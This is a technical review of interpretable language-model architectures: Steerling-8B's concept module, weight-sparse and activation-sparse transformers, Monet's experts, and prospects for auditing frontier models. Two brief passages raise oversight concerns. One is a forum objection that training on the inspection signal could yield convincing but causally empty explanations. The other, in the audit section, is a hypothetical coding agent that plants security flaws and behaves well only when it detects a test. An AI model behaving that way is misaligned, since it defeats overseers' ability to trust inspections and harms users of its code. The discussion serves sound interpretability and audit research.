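In this invented example, the vectors have two dimensions, h is (2, 1), and the stored vector for "stadium" is (1, 0.5).

| Part | Calculation | Vector | Contribution to "stadium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "sports" | 0.8 × (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| One unknown concept | 0.5 × (0.4, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.5 |
| Residual | what is left of h | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Total | | (2, 1) | 2.5 |

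Setting "sports" to zero and leaving the other two parts unchanged lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.9, exactly the amount predicted from the table. Madsen and colleagues stress this exactness because post-hoc methods can only estimate such effects.

The split would be exact for any concept vectors, though, because the residual is defined as the remainder and absorbs any error. If we replace the vector for "sports" with an arbitrary one, (0, 1), then "sports" contributes 0.4, the residual becomes (1.8, −0.4) and contributes 1.6, and the total is still 2.5. The three parts still add up to h, so the output layer receives the same input as it would without the split. How useful the concepts are therefore depends on how much of h training shifts from the residual to the concepts, and on whether the labels are accurate.

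### The four losses

Training adds four losses together. The first is the usual one for predicting the masked tokens.

The second, the concept loss, compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't indicate which words express the concept, so Madsen and colleagues calculate the probability that the concept appears at least once. If its activations at three masked tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, that probability is

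1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78

The third is a reconstruction loss, which trains the unknown part to match h minus the known part computed from the true labels. If the match were exact and the model predicted every label correctly, the residual would be zero.

The fourth, the independence loss, penalizes covariance between the known and unknown parts to make the unknown concepts less likely to duplicate the known ones. Like concept whitening, it removes only linear relationships, so the two parts can still share information. The loss also depends on the lengths of the vectors, so halving every unknown vector would cut it to a quarter without changing what the vectors encode.

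Training also uses dropout and teacher forcing. Dropout randomly removes some of the residual, so the network must learn to predict without it. Teacher forcing sometimes replaces the predicted known concepts with the true labels. Madsen and colleagues use it to limit leakage, because the prediction loss cannot train the model to encode extra information in a concept value that the model didn't predict. They used true labels all the time at first, then reduced their use to half the time during pretraining, the long first stage of training.

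### The five conditions, applied to Steerling-8B

The first three of Madsen and colleagues' five conditions for an inherently interpretable model concern causal faithfulness, and the last two concern semantic faithfulness.

| Condition | Requirement | How the design tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variable helps compute the output | The known and unknown parts are added into the vector the output layer uses |
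| Agreement | The predicted effect of an edit matches the real effect | The output layer is linear, so the effect is a simple product |
| Validity | The model encountered such edits in training | Masked words throughout, and concept edits in a later stage |
| Interpretation | The description is true of the variable | Concept labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The variables account for a stated share of the prediction | The reconstruction loss and residual dropout |

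The formula predicts an edit's effect exactly only if the edit is made after the last layer and everything else is held fixed. To steer the model, Madsen and colleagues usually add a concept's vector to h in earlier layers as well. The effect of these earlier edits passes through attention and MLP blocks, so the formula is no longer exact.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also promises to identify the training data that "drove the output". In their paper, Madsen and colleagues claim only to find training passages that the model represents similarly, and say this doesn't show that those passages influenced the answer. They add that if the same encoder produces both the prediction and the search index, the similarity reflects the model's own representation by construction. In practice, a different model produced the index, and another trained network translates between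 the two.

### Is the cost a fixed offset?

The case for scaling such a design rests on a comparison of four model families: left-to-right transformers and diffusion models of Steerling's type, each with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. The study spans three orders of magnitude of compute. For each budget, they fitted a curve to find the best model size and its loss. They then fitted a power law to the best losses to measure how quickly loss falls with compute.

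A separate fit estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives each floor with its 90% interval.

| Family | Rate at which loss falls (exponent) | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

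Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". The phrase could mislead, because the offset is in the exponents, and models with different exponents don't stay a constant distance apart. Taken literally, their fits imply that over a thousandfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss would fall by 7% relative to ordinary left-to-right models and by 12% relative to ordinary diffusion models, and that the concept models would eventually be better than both. In an earlier study, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) used three sizes per family and found nearly parallel lines, with the concept models slightly worse throughout, a gap they called a "fixed tax".

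Madsen and colleagues don't believe this either. They point out that every model size used the same concept list. The concept module accounts for about 89% of all parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models therefore perform unusually badly for their size, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. The loss floors are just as hard to believe, since there is no obvious reason why adding a constraint should lower the best achievable loss. The intervals on those floors are also very wide.

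The data show no sign of a growing penalty, but a bias that makes concept models appear to catch up could hide a slowly widening gap. A cleaner test would compare only models large enough that the module is a small part of the model.

A scaling curve with a loss floor, fitted only to smaller concept models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law predicted 2.25. The first forecast is useful for planning a training run, but it doesn't measure the performance gap at 8 billion parameters, because Steerling-8B wasn't compared with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

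The module's share of parameters also depends on keeping the list of concepts fixed. Madsen and colleagues expect the module to fall below 1% of parameters in the largest models, but they also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept uses two vectors of the same length as h, which has 4,096 entries in Steerling-8B. At that width, a million known concepts would take about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now, unless they could be stored more compactly and work equally well.

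### Do the concepts become clearer with scale?

The more surprising claim, that larger models are easier to understand, rests on four measurements. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss on new text. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts instead of the residual. The fourth, alignment, is Mistral's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a known concept promotes most match the concept's name.

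All four improved with compute in both concept families, but compute explained only 49 to 75% of the variation among models. A fit that treated parameters and training tokens as separate variables explained 62 to 94%. According to this fit, more parameters mainly improve concept detection and independence, while more data mainly improves alignment. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that no single way of dividing a compute budget is best for all four.

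Steerling-8B then provided a test of both fits.

| Measurement | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs describes the independence loss as "better than predicted", which is true only of the fit based on compute. The joint fit described the small diffusion models better, explaining 94% of the variation in this loss, but it was much worse at predicting Steerling-8B's loss, which it underestimated by a factor of 2.5. Madsen and colleagues changed the independence loss partway through training Steerling-8B, so this was an imperfect test. Before the change, the loss was 1.91, even further from the joint fit's prediction.

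The concept loss matches almost perfectly, but it's a weak test because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. Madsen and colleagues found that the labelling network assigned about eight labels to each new passage they checked. A model that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would have a concept loss of about 0.0022, hardly higher than Steerling-8B's 0.002. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports for known concepts in the release is better evidence that the detectors work. In the earlier study, Ismail and colleagues found that AUC stayed flat as models grew, so detection may not be improving much with scale.

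The two fits differ in their long-run predictions of concept contribution for the diffusion models. The compute-based fit predicts that it approaches 1, which would mean that the residual eventually stops mattering. The joint fit predicts that it levels off at 0.86, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.88. If that is right, about 14% of the score would still come from outside the concepts however large the model became.

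None of the four measurements tests directly for leakage. Alignment shows which words the "sports" variable promotes, but not whether it also becomes active for male pronouns. The independence loss compares known concepts with unknown ones, so it would not detect gender information hidden in the known concept "sports".

### What went wrong at full size

Madsen and colleagues tested their design choices on models with 1 billion parameters before the full run, which took 21 days on 320 processors. Several problems appeared only in the full run.

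In the final third of pretraining, the known and unknown concepts became entangled. The independence loss had been low for most of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two schedules that became harder at the same time. The share of masked tokens was rising towards 80%, which left the model little context, while teacher forcing was falling, so the model relied more on its own concept predictions. They had not seen this effect at the smaller scale.

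The heavy masking also seems to have damaged the model's knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, peaked around the middle of the training run and then fell by roughly a quarter. The same masking schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative in the smaller tests. The model was also weak at mathematics and code, but this was because the training data contained little of either.

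Steering also worked poorly. Madsen and colleagues chose 72 concepts at random and tried to make the model write about each one by adding the concept's vector to h. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for text quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
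| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it greatly reduced quality. For about a third of the concepts, adding the concept's own vector to the model that had learned it did not activate the concept at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model's training had not included such edits, so by their own criteria the pretrained model failed the validity condition for this kind of steering.

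Guide Labs had earlier presented steering as a success. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and reported that steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, while the text kept 84% of its quality. The two tests used different prompts and concepts, so their scores can't be compared directly. Nguyen's average can also be high even if steering fails for many individual concepts.

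Suppressing a concept is also complicated, because subtracting its vector lowers the scores of words that the concept favours but raises the scores of words whose vectors point the opposite way. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of the favoured words. This can keep publishing words out of the text, but it doesn't remove the idea of publishing from the backbone.

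### What mid-training repaired

Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens in a stage called mid-training. They went back to spreading masking levels evenly between none and all of the tokens, added mathematics and code, and reduced teacher forcing to zero. They also extended the independence loss to keep the residual separate from the known concepts, and raised residual dropout from 10% to 30%. From then on, each prediction used at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, so the list of contributions is short enough to read.

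Concept vectors were added during four short phases of training to teach the model to respond to steering. One new loss rewarded the model for activating the added concept, and another rewarded it for giving a high probability to words associated with that concept.

MMLU rose from 29.8% to 46.4%, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. The harmonic mean for steering rose from 1.02 to 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved before mid-training. Part of the steering gain came from ordinary mid-training. In a shorter experiment, 10 billion tokens of it raised the score to 1.09, and adding the steering phases raised it to 1.19. These averages don't show how many of the unresponsive concepts began to work.

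The last stage, instruction tuning, trained the model to answer requests, and the entanglement returned.

| Measurement | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Instruction tuning kept the interpretability losses from mid-training, but the independence loss still ended higher than the peak that had caused concern during pretraining. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that the concepts in an assistant's answer may differ more from those in the surrounding text than the concepts in neighbouring passages of a web page differ from each other. Since most people use instruction-tuned models, the claim that known and unknown concepts remain separate matters more for this version.

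### How capable is it?

The next table gives average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B and open models of similar size. The base-model averages cover seven tests and the instruction-tuned averages cover six, so scores can't be compared across the two columns.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
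| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and that it comes within about 10% of their average. That average is 57.8, and Steerling-8B's score is 11% lower. This is respectable for a first model trained on a modest budget, though the comparison models are fairly old. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B is 26% below the others' average.

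These differences don't show how much interpretability lowers performance, because the models also differ in data, training and compute, and most write from left to right. The closest comparison is LLaDA, which is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Its base model scores ten points higher, but extra compute, better data or the lack of a concept module could each explain some of that difference.

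### The residual, and what counts as a concept

Guide Labs' original design had no residual. Ismail and colleagues rebuilt h from the known and unknown concepts alone, so every prediction had to pass through those concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tested leaving out the residual at 1 billion parameters. This made the model a strict bottleneck, at least in form, and raised concept contribution to 1 by construction, but it lowered capability so much that they decided to keep the residual.

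Guide Labs reports, however, that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be right. Steerling-8B was trained with a residual and with dropout, so it had already learned to work with parts of the residual missing. And a benchmark where the model only chooses among a few answers may require less detail than writing text does.

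The concept contribution of 0.876 counts known and unknown concepts together, so it is only an upper limit on the share that comes from concepts labelled in advance. It would be about the same if the known concepts supplied 80% of the score and the unknown ones 8%, or the other way round. An auditor would need the two shares separately.

Another weakness of the formula is that it adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The final score is 1, which could be attributed entirely to the residual, but the concept contribution would be 10/11, or 0.91.

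Unknown concepts make up three quarters of the model's concept vocabulary, and people can name them only after training. Guide Labs does this by finding the tokens that each concept promotes most and looking for a common theme (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). Some are easy to recognise, such as British spelling, words for "you" in six languages, and damaged text encoding. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, most unknown concepts scored between about 0.20 and 0.30, and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. But a language model rated both groups as similarly clear.

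This is post-hoc interpretability, much like naming the entries of a sparse autoencoder. One advantage is that these vectors are part of Steerling-8B and were trained with it. But the names are still guesses about what a variable means, and no label chosen before training constrains them.

### Does training on the explanation spoil it?

A post on the forum LessWrong, which has the same title as the *Steerling-8B* release, raises a more basic objection. It compares the concept module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer and trained to match labels, and calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", an AI safety term for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way might learn to produce convincing explanations while the concepts it displays have no causal effect on its decisions.

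Madsen and colleagues argue that the concepts in Steerling-8B help cause its output. Each concept is a term in the sum that produces the output, rather than a report from a separate network, so removing one changes the score by a known amount. They also argue that built-in labels are more stable than explanations found afterwards, because two training runs share the same list of concepts even if everything else about the models differs.

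This answer is right about edits to the sum, but it doesn't address the whole objection. The split is exact for any concept vectors, as the example with the arbitrary vector showed, so exactness is no evidence that the model came to rely on its named concepts. Concept contribution is relevant to that question, but it only measures known and unknown concepts combined. The module also comes after the last layer, and the backbone before it is as opaque as any other transformer, so the module can show that "sports" raised the score of "stadium" but not why the backbone activated "sports".

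The exact sum also can't show that the label is accurate, and the training schedule gives some reason for concern. During teacher forcing, the output layer often received true labels, which left less room for hidden information. By the end of mid-training, it received only the model's own activations, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Soft values like these leaked information in the image models. Researchers could apply the same leakage measures to Steerling-8B by checking whether its predicted concepts reveal more about the next token than the true labels do. Guide Labs ran all the tests of Steerling-8B described here, but it has published the base model's weights and code, so outside researchers can run this check.

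## Does building in sparsity keep large networks traceable?

Steerling-8B has named variables after its last layer, but its backbone is as hard to follow as any other transformer. Sparse designs are meant to make the rest of the network traceable by limiting how many connections a neuron has, how many neurons can be active on one token, or how many small sub-networks, called experts, process it. The designer doesn't give any variable a meaning in advance, but if few enough parts contribute to an output, a person could follow the computation and work out what each part means. The limits might also make the parts easier to name, because superposition relies on each feature using many neurons or connections.

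### An early warning from softmax linear units

In a standard MLP, each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons compete. Their activation function, SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Since the softmax weights add up to one, large inputs suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature therefore keeps its strength if it is confined to one neuron but loses most of it if it is spread over many.

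On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The Anthropic team recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean and rescales it to a standard size. With the LayerNorm, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Evaluators then spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which design it came from. They looked at the text that activated each neuron most and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the sparse design raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that larger models may represent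 subtler concepts that take longer to recognise.

The LayerNorm may also have brought back what SoLU suppressed. Suppose a feature gives four neurons the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks them to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which a person looking for strong activations would ignore. LayerNorm turns them back into (1, −1, 1, −1), a vector as long as the one it produces from (4, 0, 0, 0), so the feature can still affect the output at full strength.

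There is some evidence that this happened. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, though the effect was large. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their interpretability measure, since one can learn little about the weaker activations from the strongest ones. The fall-off at 50 billion parameters and the hidden features are reasons to be cautious about readable neurons in a small sparse model.

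### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The design also makes activations mildly sparse, leaving about a quarter of them nonzero.

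Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tests to find out which parts of the model perform a task. In each test, the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. They then pruned the model separately for each test by training an on/off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. They trained the switches to keep the test loss low while leaving few nodes on, usually with a target loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit.

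The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quote of either type. Another becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote. The final position therefore attends to that token.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, positive or negative, to the final position.
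4. That signal raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have understood this circuit even without the test.

A circuit for nested lists provides a stronger check. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. But the circuit's components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the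 circuit without knowing the task. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

### What happens as weight-sparse models grow

At the same training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits pruned from dense models. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss.

Larger models improved this trade-off between capability and interpretability. When Gao and colleagues widened a network and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. This is encouraging, but the added parameters are all zeros. A much more capable model would presumably need more nonzero weights too, and the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of them while keeping the model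 interpretable.

More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. A second measure of interpretability was whether each node could be replaced by a simple two-valued switch, which would make it easier to describe. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights usually did better on this measure but had larger circuits.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 processor does about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits, which can handle scattered weights. Better software could reduce the computation needed, but Gao and colleagues conclude that unstructured sparse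 networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the computation required and the size limit as unsolved problems.

### Are the small circuits faithful?

A small circuit that solves a task may not be the one the full network uses. Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, but acknowledged that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of causal faithfulness. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on simple stories and found more serious problems.

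Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she". Pruning had apparently created a mechanism for a task that training would not have rewarded.

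In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with "him". Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name, where the model can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or taking the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule gives the right answer. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must mostly have used the first rule, but many pruned circuits got nearly all of them wrong. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

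Normalization was part of the problem, as it had been with SoLU. Pruning removes most of the signal, and the final normalization then amplifies what is left. When Drori fixed the normalization at its original values, the circuits needed to reach the same loss became much larger. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas the OpenAI team set them to their average values. Averages may give more faithful circuits, but with them the pronoun circuit in Drori's models needed about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that these results are weak evidence about weight-sparse training itself. That seems right, but the 16-fold advantage was measured with this kind of pruning, so it needs retesting with a more faithful method.

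In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time rather than pruning the model for a task. They found the text where the model's predictions changed most and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only elsewhere recovered no more than 25%. They then repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

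About 15% of the nonzero weights in an OpenAI sparse model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. In dense models, the share was 1.5% for Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70m. This is good evidence that weight sparsity makes individual connections easier to describe. But roughly 85 to 90% of the connections in the sparse models still have no reliable description of this kind, and the rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it does.

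### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models require so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge translates the dense model's internal vectors into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation and good predictions from hybrid networks, in which the calculation starts in one model, passes through a bridge, and finishes in the other.

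In one experiment, researchers gave the sparse and dense models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to the value for a single quote, translated the change through a bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

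Both models had four layers, and the researchers chose the signals by hand. The results show that the dense model responds sensibly to a translated change, but not that it computes the answer through the same circuit as the sparse model. Training a bridged model on all of a frontier model's behaviour would also be prohibitively expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow area, such as deception or refusal.

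### Limiting activity instead of connections

Another approach leaves the weights dense but lets only a few neurons activate at each token. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. At every token, each MLP keeps the eight strongest of its 8,192 neurons and sets the rest to zero.

In a test similar to Bai and Ma's, a language model described 100 of the sparse model's neurons, and its descriptions correctly predicted whether new passages would activate them 86.6% of the time. A dense model with the same loss scored 60.5%, and guessing would score 50%. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so width alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the sparse model needed MLPs eight times as wide as the first dense model's to match its loss.

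From 35 small models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. They take this as a sign that larger interpretable models are possible. But in their widest model with eight active neurons, 22.9% of neurons were almost never active, so extra width may become less useful. They also traced individual predictions to circuits with a median of 12 neurons by setting all other neurons to zero. Drori's doubts about that method apply here too.

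Codebook features, introduced in 2023, use a similar idea. At each layer, the network replaces its internal vector with a combination of a few entries from a learned list. Yutong Gao and colleagues, in their survey of interpretable language models, call the method's behaviour in larger models an open question. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method has been tested on models of up to 410 million parameters, and explains that a long list at every layer takes too much memory and computation.

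Mack and colleagues' own design, ParityTransformer, computes the entries instead of storing them. Each entry is a fixed direction whose signs come from the binary digits of its index, and any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The directions have no meaning at the start, so the rest of the network has to learn to use them. Mack and colleagues trained models with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On several interpretability tests, these models did as well as or better than dense models with sparse autoencoders added afterwards.

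The larger ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens of training to match a dense model trained on 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that it takes 8 to 14 times the total training compute of a dense model, far below the estimate for sparse weights. The design places its bottlenecks only before the MLP blocks, so it doesn't make attention sparse.

### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. When a layer has only a handful of experts, each has to cover many unrelated subjects. *MONET* (Park, Ahn et al., 2025) increased the number to 262,144 per layer so that each expert could specialise in one subject.

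Storing so many separate experts would take too much memory. Monet instead builds them from parts. In one version, it stores 512 first layers and 512 second layers, and any first layer can combine with any second layer:

expert(i, j) = Vⱼ · σ(Uᵢx)

Here σ is the activation function, and the formula leaves out small constant terms. This gives 512 × 512 experts from 1,024 stored parts. A second version, which splits each expert lengthwise, performed better. The table compares it with ordinary models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Scores are averages over eight benchmarks, with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt.

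| Ordinary model | Monet | No examples: ordinary, Monet | Five examples: ordinary, Monet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 850 million | 46.3, 45.3 | 49.2, 48.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion | 48.4, 47.8 | 51.8, 51.0 |
| 3.8 billion | 4.1 billion | 52.0, 51.1 | 56.7, 55.0 |

The performance gap is small, but it doesn't shrink steadily with size, and with five examples it is widest for the largest model. Park and colleagues also report that switching off groups of experts could remove knowledge of particular subjects or languages, or reduce toxic output, without harming general performance.

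It is less clear that each expert has a single meaning. Training rewards the router for using the experts evenly and for choosing confidently among them, but neither reward requires an expert to stick to one subject. The experts also aren't independent, since each has two parts and shares each part with 511 other experts. One published example, labelled "Chemical Compounds", responds to SO₂ and HClO. It also responds strongly to the "F" in "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be names of nutritional products, so a more accurate label might be "letters in formula-like names".

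Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already provide some of this benefit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that single neurons inside experts often identified concepts nearly as well as larger groups of neurons did, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. But Korznikov and colleagues cite other work in which the active units of such models still mix concepts. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a progress report on work that builds on Monet, still treats the idea as one that could fail.

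### What does sparsity guarantee?

| Design | True by construction | Has to be checked after training |
|---|---|---|
| Derived layer | The form of the calculation | Whether it makes the intended progress |
| Strict concept bottleneck | The output depends only on the named variables | Whether each variable contains only its concept |
| Sparse weights | Most connections are absent | What the parts mean, and how many a behaviour uses |
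| Sparse activations or experts | Few units are active on each token | What the units mean, and what the dense parts do |

An absent connection is useful because nobody has to interpret it. If no chain of nonzero weights links one neuron to another, the first cannot send the second a signal through the weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by one of the OpenAI paper's authors, calls this the method's big advantage because it rules out the stray connections that appear when many features share one space. Neurons can still affect each other without a chain of weights between them, however. Normalization depends on every entry of a vector, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations can switch a neuron off because neurons it isn't connected to are more active.

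Sparse designs also avoid the problem of incomplete concept lists, because the network can learn any useful features during training. But their parts aren't named, so someone has to find the relevant ones and describe them, and those descriptions can be wrong, as with Monet's chemistry expert. Sparsity therefore makes post-hoc interpretation easier, but people still have to do it.

Limiting each neuron's connections also doesn't limit the size of a whole computation. In a comment on leogao's 2025 forum post announcing the OpenAI paper, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would reach larger circuits, such as those behind a model's high-level goals. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if the method scales well, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. They also think capable models may do some things in ways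 that have no simple description.

Dense models may be easier to trace than this work assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly through those neurons. OpenAI's 16-fold comparison suggests that built-in sparsity still gives smaller circuits, but it comes from small models trained on code, and a dense model would take far less compute to train.

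## Could such designs make frontier systems auditable?

In an audit, someone outside the development team examines a model and decides whether claims about it are true. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, never deliberately leaves security flaws in its code. Testing the agent on sample tasks can't settle this, because it might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Looking inside the model could help if the resulting explanations meet four requirements.

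The explanations have to cover the whole computation, because the decision to leave a flaw could arise in any part of it, and the labels have to be true. Both conditions must still hold after further training, since developers keep training their models. The auditor also needs to be able to check all this without taking the developer's word for it.

| Need | Derived layers (CRATE) | Concept bottleneck (Steerling-8B) | Sparse weights |
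|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A formula for every layer | The last step only | Every connection, but circuits may be huge |
| True labels | No labels | Chosen in advance for a quarter of the concepts, with leakage unmeasured | Written after training, and reliable for about 15% of weights |
| Stability | Ordinary training already moves layers away from the objective | Known and unknown concepts overlap more after instruction tuning | Untested |
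| Outside checks | Need the weights | Need the weights and the concept annotations | Need the weights |

Sparse networks come closest to offering the coverage and outside checks an audit needs, because anyone with the weights can see which connections are missing. They also need far more compute to train than the other two designs.

### Checking without trusting the developer

Guide Labs has published the weights of Steerling-8B's base model, so outsiders can test the company's claims. Leading labs usually keep their weights secret. Even if one of them let an auditor examine a model, the lab's customers could not tell whether the model they were using was the one audited.

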